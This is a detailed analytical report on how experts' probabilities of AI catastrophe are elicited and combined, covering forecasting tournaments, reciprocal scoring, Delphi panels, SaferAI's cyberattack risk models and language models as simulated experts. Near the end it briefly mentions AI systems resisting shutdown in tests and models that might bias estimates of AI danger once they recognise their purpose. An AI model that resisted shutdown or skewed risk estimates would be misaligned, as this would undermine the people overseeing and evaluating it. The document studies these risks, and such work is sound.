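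The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer on a broader question about whether AI would cause severe harms, such as a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement was about timing and whether AI could kill everyone.

The Institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and the funder's staff helped find the concerned ones. The medians, 0.12% and 20%, come from two hand-picked groups, so their midpoint is not an estimate of what specialists in general believe.

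### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy once the outcome is known. For extinction by 2100, the organisers would have to wait decades and could pay only if humanity survived. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) also points out that few short-term outcomes can stand in for the long-term one. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

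*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question seriously, the best way to predict their answers is to research it too.

In their model, a forecaster who answers f loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth θ, and π(f − f̄)² for missing the others' average f̄. Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best answer is

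f = (α E[θ] + π E[f̄]) / (α + π),

where E[ ] means the forecaster's best estimate. If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's best estimate of the truth is also the best estimate of the average, so honesty pays.

But suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is 1%, expects the others to say 5%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. Their best answer is (1 + 4 × 5)/5 = 4.2%. If the others are wrong, the prize moves this forecaster's answer towards their mistake. If the whole group makes the same mistake, everyone can score well and nobody will discover the error. As their main defence, Karger and Monrad's team propose recruiting people with strong records, whom the others have no reason to think biased.

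Researchers tested the method on ten questions about the following month, such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group could win prizes for being close to the truth, one for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and one by lottery. The typical error of the middle estimates was almost the same in the first two groups, and both did better than the lottery group. When the researchers scored the full set of quantiles, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group predicting the truth.

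This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people work harder than a lottery does, but much weaker evidence about how well it works for extinction forecasts. The superforecasters in the experiment could look up last week's oil price and were themselves competing to be accurate, so predicting their answers meant predicting something close to the truth. Nobody knows whether a panel's median probability of extinction by 2100 is close to the truth.

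The tournament's version asked participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of other people's forecasts. Separating the two removed the reason to shift one's own forecast towards the group's, but it also meant that only the predictions were scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that most of the prize money rewarded things other than predicting extinction, including persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events.

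Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower risks. The AI experts' median forecast was 12% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction, but among the top-scoring fifth, only five people, the medians were 3% and 0.24%. A worried expert who wrongly assumed others were equally worried would have scored badly even if the worry was justified, and Karger and Rosenberg's team found that the most worried participants did overestimate other people's forecasts. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another.

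### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
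|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results came from the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they are not independent. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by between two and four to one. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would give a ratio of 65 to one.

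The results do not show that the experts are right about catastrophe. Even assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters gave a median probability of extinction of only 1%, so correcting their view of AI progress would not by itself bring them to the experts' figure. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy. Both overestimated progress in green technology. The typical individual in either group failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

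The Institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Cooke's method would weight panelists by their answers to the questions used to measure accuracy, and the 38 questions here are more than twice the minimum that Hanea and Nane recommend. But given this lack of correlation, weighting by accuracy would not have consistently raised or lowered the estimate of AI risk. Predicting the price of hydrogen in 2024 also has less in common with predicting extinction than judging a moderate flood has with judging a severe one.

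### The Institute's 2026 survey

In 2025 the Institute began surveying a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, universities and policy work. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. The Institute plans to run the panel for three years. It has begun to repeat questions, which makes it possible to see whether the same people change their minds. The first question repeated was about AI's effect on society by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

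In the panel's ninth survey, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Assuming the event happens, both groups gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and, apparently on the same assumption, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031.

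The Institute also asked about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| Assumed progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
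| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Participants who expected high risks and those who expected low risks agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

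Each of these six figures assumes a particular scenario, so calculating an overall probability also requires the probability of each scenario. If rapid progress had a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, for instance, the overall risk by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. In 2025 the panel had considered such scenarios, but it estimated what share of panellists would eventually say that each one best matched reality. An answer of 23% could come from someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose a scenario, or from someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, then corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected.

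The 2022 experts gave nearly the same catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, without assuming any rate of progress. The 2026 experts gave 10% even when they assumed rapid progress. Different people answered, so this does not show that experts have become less worried, but the 2026 panel's estimates were no higher even though progress had been faster than the 2022 panel expected.

### The Delphi study

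Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the specialists saw one another's answers and anonymous reasons. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Each specialist rated only the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

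For each risk, a specialist divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Assuming that governments and companies took no extra precautions, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% average probability of catastrophic harm. These were the five with the highest expected severity:

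| Risk | Probability of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

With "pragmatic" precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The researchers did not specify the precautions, and they acknowledge that different specialists may have imagined different policies.

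### Checking the figures against one another

If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85.

Even with pragmatic precautions, the same calculation for all 24 risks gives a combined probability of at least 80%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, since they did not ask for a combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. Correlation can greatly lower the combined probability. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the world is dangerous, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that otherwise none of them can cause one. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 25%. In the dangerous world, though, about seven of the 18 risks would reach the catastrophic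 level by 2030, which is also hard to believe.

No amount of correlation can bring the total below the largest single figure, 21.5%. The Institute's experts gave much lower odds for the near future. A 62% chance of a major event by 2050, and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 if it comes at all, give

0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%.

Multiplying medians gives only an approximate figure, and if the experts meant the 25% as an outright probability, the figure is 25%. Either way it is far below 85%, although the Institute's threshold was easier to meet because it required 50 deaths instead of a million, and the same $100 billion in damage.

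The definitions explain part of this difference. The Delphi study counted harm to democracy, privacy and civil rights, so a government that used AI to end free elections could cause a catastrophe without killing anyone. Its question also covered harm over five years, while the Institute's covered an event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses would pass $100 billion in five years without any single large attack, though AI would be responsible for only some of them. The 18 risks can also overlap, since one attack with an AI-designed disease could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competition between developers.

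The choice of average matters too. The Delphi team reported means, while the Institute reported medians. If three people answer 2%, 5% and 50%, their median is 5% and their mean is 19%. The Delphi specialists may also have been more worried to begin with, because some had nominated themselves and all rated dangers they had chosen to study.

These differences could explain much of the gap, but nobody can say how much because neither panel answered the other's question. Saeri and colleagues write that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a weak check, because a forecast of 2% would agree with a Delphi figure of 20%. They also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most safety frameworks. But those frameworks depend on a shared definition of catastrophe, and the researchers note that small changes to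 their scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

The Institute's figures are more consistent. Under rapid progress, the experts' median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 were 10% from AI and 15% from any cause, which leaves about 5% for everything else. Under slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is 6.7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. The implied risk from other causes is therefore nearly the same in both scenarios, as one would expect if the experts answered the two questions consistently.

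The superforecasters' answers in 2022 were less consistent for the smallest probabilities. Their medians for catastrophes by 2100 caused by AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural events add up to 8%, close to their 9% for any cause. For extinction, the medians for the same four causes add up to 0.47%, about half their 1% for any cause. Medians need not add up exactly, and there may be other causes, but the twofold difference suggests that people judge probabilities below 1% only roughly.

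### What the panels took from structured elicitation

Each panel used some of the methods that engineers had developed for reactors and pipes:

| | 2022 tournament | 2023 collaboration | Delphi study | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise definition of the event | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Written reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discussion | In teams | Online and by video | Anonymous, between rounds | No |
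| Questions with known answers | 38 by 2025 | Most due by 2030 | No | Some due within a few years |
| Weights based on performance | No | No | No | No |
| Combined result | Median of each group | Median of each group | Mean | Median of each group |

The panels were much larger than the NRC's, and the tournament's participants worked for months. However, the organisers asked for the probability of a catastrophe by a given date, but not how uncertain each person was about the underlying rate. An analyst who uses the 62% as a prior therefore has to decide how much hypothetical data it should count as.

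The published medians also don't show how much the experts disagreed or how uncertain each one was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variance in the standing panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The NRC's geometric means for pipe breaks left out disagreement in the same way.

Precise definitions can also exclude relevant events. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The Institute did not count this because the company had already released them, though someone interested in whether governments will act against dangerous AI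 might reasonably have counted it.

### Should such probabilities guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI. They consider the 2022 tournament the best exercise of its kind but find its answers too scattered to use. A quarter of its AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

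Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good forecasting record. Car insurers can use earlier accidents by similar drivers. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use physics to work out how frequency falls with size and how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. For human extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animals and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also see no theory reliable enough to replace the missing cases.

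A forecaster could exaggerate every remote risk and still keep an excellent record. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the forecaster without the 1% floor would get the better logarithmic score.

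The test would be much easier if both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%. Something over a thousand questions would then be enough, though that is still far more than any panel has answered. Testing a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 would take about a hundred times as many. Even then, a good record on rare floods or plane crashes might not carry over to AI.

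Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that reciprocal scoring can help. It depends on forecasters getting closer to the truth by working harder, and they think there is too little evidence about extinction for that. Now that the tournament's medians are public, future participants can start from them, so later panels might agree more closely without having learned anything.

They expect most errors to be overestimates. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They don't consider possible underestimates, because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict AI development. Safety regulators have often placed that burden on the other side, as the NRC did with its rule on large pipe breaks.

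If governments must use someone's figures, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the superforecasters' to the experts'. The results on AI progress count against that preference, at least for questions about AI. One reader of their essay also objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. But when a policy has serious drawbacks, a government still has to judge whether the danger justifies them, even if it refuses to state a probability.

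Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. It applies less to the event in the 62% forecast, because infrastructure failures and cyberattacks have happened before and AI has begun to play a part in them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because the outcomes arrive soon enough to show who forecasts well.

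In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than one number. He compares the problem to rolling a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. Judging by the visible sides alone, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But any of the three hidden sides could also have a star, so the die has at least one starred side and at most four. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

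For AI, an expert would state how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe (C), how strong it is against one (N), and how much is unknown (I), with the three adding up to 1. Lohn derives the ordinary probability as C / (C + N), so very different states of knowledge can give the same answer:

| C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

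The first expert knows a great deal and sees a three in four chance of no catastrophe, while the second knows almost nothing. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 could have had the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, although their probabilities differed by a factor of 250. They would then have agreed about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them.

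A Bayesian can reply that the spread of a distribution for the rate already shows how much an expert knows. Lohn answers that such a distribution usually assumes a shape that nobody can justify, as the three curves through the tank engineers' quartiles did. But a regulator weighing costs against benefits needs an expected loss, and the second expert's range for the chance of catastrophe, 0.1% to 99.7%, could justify almost any decision.

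Combining experts' answers is also harder with his method than with ordinary pooling. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If it is evidence against a catastrophe, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, which is lower than either expert's own. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be worse at stating Belief than probability because they have had less practice. The analyst can at least ask each expert how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is, instead of guessing what the remaining 80% or 85% means.

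## AI risk models that elicit one step at a time

The panels of 2022 to 2026 mostly asked for the probability of a whole catastrophe. For core melts, Rasmussen's team had instead estimated the probabilities of the separate failures that lead to one and multiplied them. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have adapted this approach to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to write a scenario, split it into steps, link each step to an ability that evaluators can measure, and ask experts for the values. The researchers have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, but believe it would also suit biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and loss of control over an AI system.

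### From a scenario to a set of questions

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of each give 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so the modellers keep a few that are common, realistic or newly possible with AI. The expected harm per year from one scenario is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success.

If 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year.

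The modellers then split the probability of success into steps, and estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Narrow steps are easier to judge and to match with a test of AI ability. But each split commits the modellers to a particular account of the attack, which will miss some routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for. Experts may also imagine different methods at different steps, so the product of their answers may not be the probability of any possible attack. A model can include a term for routes nobody has listed, but the SaferAI team set it to zero for simplicity. The Lewis group's doubts about missing paths in WASH-1400 therefore apply here.

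The modellers start with values for attacks without AI. They take these from past cases and statistics, and an expert reviews them. To test the review, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. When the team raised one from 50% to 85%, he called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. However, he was only one person, and the team had warned him that some values might be false.

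The modellers estimate the effect of AI using a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. They ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten, and to estimate how likely an attacker with full access to that system is to succeed at this step. The modellers repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and draw a curve through the answers. When a developer releases a new system, the modellers can look up its score and read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again. This stops working once AI systems solve the whole benchmark, because their scores no longer differ.

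### The IDEA protocol

The SaferAI team used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first studies the scenario and gives private estimates with reasons. A facilitator then leads a discussion, focusing on the values the experts disagree about most. Afterwards, each expert gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates using a formula.

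For each value at each level of AI ability, the experts answer a question in four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in your range?

Suppose an expert gives a lowest estimate of 10%, a highest of 40% and a best guess of 20%, and is 80% confident that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The analyst can treat 10% and 40% as the 10th and 90th percentiles and fit a curve. If the expert had been only 60% confident, the same two values would be the 20th and 80th percentiles, and the curve would be wider.

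As in SHELF, experts give the extremes first. The fourth part lets them choose a range that means something to them instead of having to construct a 90% range. But this only works if they can tell 80% confidence from 90%, and O'Hagan's students could not tell "95% confident" from "almost sure".

The experts also estimate averages, such as the mean damage per successful attack. An expert's range covers uncertainty about that mean but not how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the risk when a few attacks do most of the damage, and recommend modelling extreme cases separately.

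### Two panels on AI-assisted cyberattacks

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, an initial pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked about one technical step in a criminal group's attack on a large company. They invited 20 specialists, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

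The experts were told that the group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI, a figure supplied by professional forecasters. They then considered five puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each puzzle and answer, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise their answers.

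The experts estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the probability of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a system able to solve all the puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. According to Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, the experts worked in two groups, whose averages differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five puzzles. That difference is larger than the estimated increase of five to ten points from the AI systems of the time.

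The second panel had nine experts and more time than the first. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios and asked the panel about one, in which criminals break into an organisation and demand a ransom. The experts estimated ten values at five levels of AI ability, in two rounds with a discussion between them. Each question had four parts, so a complete set of answers came to 200 numbers per round.

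The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the assumed AI system became more capable. At the highest level, the median expert expected 30 criminal groups instead of 10, and 400 attempts per group each year instead of 200. These two changes alone would multiply the number of attacks by six. The first-round means, 52 groups and 524 attempts, would multiply the number by nearly 14. This difference comes partly from the experts' revisions and partly from using means instead of medians.

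Language models estimated AI's effect for the other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the results suggested that existing AI systems had already increased the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics could identify which values they disputed.

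### Multiplying four uncertain steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and an expert's median for each, given that the earlier ones have happened, is 10%. The median for the catastrophe is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that each probability is uncertain by a factor of three, so that its 90% range runs from 3.3% to 30%. For a log-normal distribution, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is

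σ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668.

Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms. If the four errors are independent, their variances add too, so the standard deviation doubles and the factor of three becomes 3² = 9. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the factor is

3^√(4(1 + 3ρ)).

The next table shows how much this matters. The means allow for the fact that no probability can exceed 100%.

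| Correlation between errors | Factor either way | 90% range for the catastrophe | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 4,100 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 in 320,000 to 1 in 310 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 | 81 | 1 in 810,000 to 1 in 120 | 1 in 330 |

The median is 1 in 10,000 in every row, but the mean rises twelvefold from the first row to the last. Assuming independence means assuming that an estimate that is too low at one step will often be offset by one that is too high at another.

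Most current AI risk models treat the steps as independent, which is a poor assumption. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 specialists, points out that AI abilities tend to improve together. An expert who underestimates the next generation of systems will probably do so at every step. Models assume independence partly because correlations are laborious to estimate. A model with four steps has six pairs of steps to consider, and one with ten steps has 45.

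The SaferAI calculation preserves some of the correlation between steps. A computer draws thousands of possible sets of values, each from a single expert. Suppose one expert puts all four steps at 30% and another puts them all at 3.3%. Their products average about 1 in 250, whereas averaging the two experts at each step before multiplying would give only 1 in 1,300. But this method captures only correlation that comes from differences between experts. If they all underestimate the next generation of AI, they will err in the same direction, and the draws will not reflect that shared error.

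The steps themselves can also depend on one another. Suppose that one attacker in ten is skilled and succeeds at each step 70% of the time, while the rest succeed 3.3% of the time. Across all attackers, each step still has a 10% success rate. But the chance of completing all four is

0.1 × 0.7⁴ + 0.9 × 0.033⁴ = 2.4%,

or 240 times the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying the four averages. Attackers who complete the first step are mostly skilled, so the correct conditional probabilities are 10%, 50%, 69% and 70%. The SaferAI questions do ask for conditional probabilities. An expert who considers each step separately may still answer for a typical attacker, when the typical attacker has already failed. WASH-1400 faced the same difficulty with its three control rods.

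### Language models as simulated experts

Panels like these need people who understand both cyberattacks and AI, and workshop participants said few people do. The SaferAI method can also take a month of part-time work for one scenario. Some participants suggested superforecasters, but it is unclear whether superforecasters could judge the technical steps in an attack.

SaferAI therefore also gave the questions to language models, each with a description of an imaginary expert to imitate. For the ransom scenario, these simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but with a lower total risk and less uncertainty. They expressed more doubt than the humans that an AI system good at hacking puzzles would be useful in a real attack.

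Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly, although Fritz had also co-written the ransom study. Each panel had five simulated experts, all run on the same language model. They first took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results, hid one result, showed the panel the rest, and asked for the missing success rate. Panels run on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the remaining results.

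When the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the estimates became nearly useless, so the panels had been using knowledge of the systems rather than just filling gaps in a pattern. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden system had outperformed all those shown, which is the situation most like forecasting a catastrophe. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn that these ranges are not confidence intervals, so the figures do not measure overconfidence directly.

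They then repeated human elicitations. On the pilot study's questions, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human group by an average of 5.0 percentage points. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart, so the panel must have differed from the other group by at least 11.6, and nobody knows which human group was closer to the truth.

In the ransom study, the simulated panels did well on probabilities but diverged on quantities. These are the medians at the highest level of AI ability:

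| Value | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The choice of language model therefore changed the number of attacks by a factor of 19. Changing the expert that a model simulated made much less difference, so five simulated experts on one model are closer to one independent opinion than to five. In the first round, two experts simulated on the same model differed by about 2.4 percentage points, while the same expert simulated on two models differed by 4.8. After the panels saw a summary of their answers, the gap between experts shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4.

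Another disagreement came from the wording of a question. The experts' information sheet stated that 30% of victims paid, and that they paid $550,000 on average. The question could mean the average among those who paid, or the average over all successful attacks, which is $165,000. The human panel used the first reading, while four of the five simulated experts on each panel used the second. Seeing the others' answers worsened the Claude panel's only answer with the intended reading, which fell from $575,000 to $275,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' written reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again, after which all the starting estimates were close to the human ones. Repeating the whole ransom study had cost $11 with one model and $76 with the other, and had taken about 11 minutes each time.

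A model's agreement with humans is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate. The humans and the models received the same starting values, and they agreed best where AI was assumed to add little, so a model could have nearly matched the humans by repeating the starting value. Humans and models may also share mistakes because they learned from the same literature. Agreement between models is weak evidence too. In a repeat of a study on melting ice sheets, both models estimated that sea level would rise about 65 mm by 2050 under strong warming, while the human median was 120 mm. Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can conclusively prove an estimate of something nobody can observe.

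Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem that AI systems would be estimating the danger of AI systems. As these systems become more capable, they may recognise what the estimates are for and give biased answers. Policymakers may also distrust even accurate estimates. The workshop's participants still wanted more research on simulated experts, because human experts are scarce and expensive.

### Possible seed questions

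Neither human panel weighted its experts by their answers to seed questions. As Jackson and colleagues point out, waiting for a catastrophe to validate an AI risk model would defeat the model's purpose, so seed questions would have to be about smaller events or precursors.

| Seed question | What the answer measures | What separates it from a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system's score in an unpublished evaluation | Ability at set tasks | Whether attackers use the system, whether it works against real defences, and the harm done |
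| The result of a trial comparing people with and without AI | Success at one or a few steps | The remaining steps, the number of attackers, and the harm done |
| Next year's count of AI-assisted attacks in a named database | Frequency of ordinary attacks that someone reported | Whether much larger attacks follow the same pattern |

Evaluation scores are the easiest to obtain. A developer or government institute could ask the experts for predictions shortly before publishing a result, and Lorenz and Fritz have already tested language models this way, using hidden scores. One of their benchmarks had results for ten AI systems on three types of task, which would supply 30 questions. But an expert who misjudged one system would probably miss all three of its scores, so the questions would count for fewer than 30 independent ones, as the repeated measurements at Dutch water stations did. A good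 record would also show only that the expert understood AI systems, and would be little evidence that they understood criminals or a hospital's defences.

Trials in which some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it, often called uplift studies, come closer to providing what the models need. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before the results of such studies come out, and think this is probably the least noisy test available. In the four-step example, a trial that settled one probability exactly would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 9 to 6.7 if the errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, it would reduce it from 32 to about 8, because the result would also indicate how far the other estimates were wrong. But trials are expensive and soon out of date, and a panel would need many of them to reach the 15 seed questions that Hanea and Nane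 recommend. They also leave out the police and the adapting defenders that a real attacker would face.

Incident counts concern real harm. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, ransom attacks per criminal group increase substantially once AI systems can solve an entire benchmark, enough for security companies to notice. This prediction is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. But criminals and defenders adopt new AI systems at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which system had caused a change. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of security flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part, and that estimates of damage vary greatly between sources. An analyst can avoid some of these problems by asking only what number a named database will publish. That question will have a clear answer, but an expert may predict it well by understanding how the database collects reports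 rather than how often attacks happen.

There are no past catastrophes from loss of control over an AI system, and no established rates of smaller ones. The available seed questions would mostly be about evaluation results, such as whether a system resists shutdown in a test. An expert who predicted every result correctly would still have to judge whether a system would behave the same way outside the test, whether people could stop it, and how much harm it would do before they did.

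## Updating an elicited AI prior on few or no incident reports

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 62% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The survey closed in June 2026, so the forecast covers about 24.5 years. By mid-November, AI developers had disclosed no incidents close to that size. How much this should lower the 62% depends on how confident the expert was in that estimate, which the Institute did not ask.

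### Two priors that give the same 62%

Under a gamma prior with shape a and exposure b, the probability of no event in T years is (b/(b + T))^a. Setting this to 0.38 for T = 24.5 gives one equation with two unknowns, so an analyst can pick any shape and solve for the exposure:

b = 24.5 / (0.38^(−1/a) − 1).

A shape of 0.5 gives an exposure of 4.1 years and a shape of 5 gives 115 years, and both priors fit the expert's answer exactly.

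| | Loose prior (0.5 events in 4.1 years) | Tight prior (5 events in 115 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the rate | 1 in 2,100, 1 in 18 and 1 in 2 years | 1 in 58, 1 in 25 and 1 in 13 years |
| Mean rate | 1 in 8 years | 1 in 23 years |
| Change in the mean after one quiet year | Falls by 20% | Falls by 1% |
| Change in the mean after a year with one event | Multiplied by 2.4 | Multiplied by 1.2 |
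| Chance of an event in the remaining 23.5 years, after a quiet year | 58% | 60% |
| Chance of another event in the remaining 23.5 years, after one event | 92% | 67% |

The loose prior has a much higher mean because it gives some weight to rates of one event every two or three years. At such rates, about ten events would happen by 2050, but the 62% is the probability of at least one event, however many occur.

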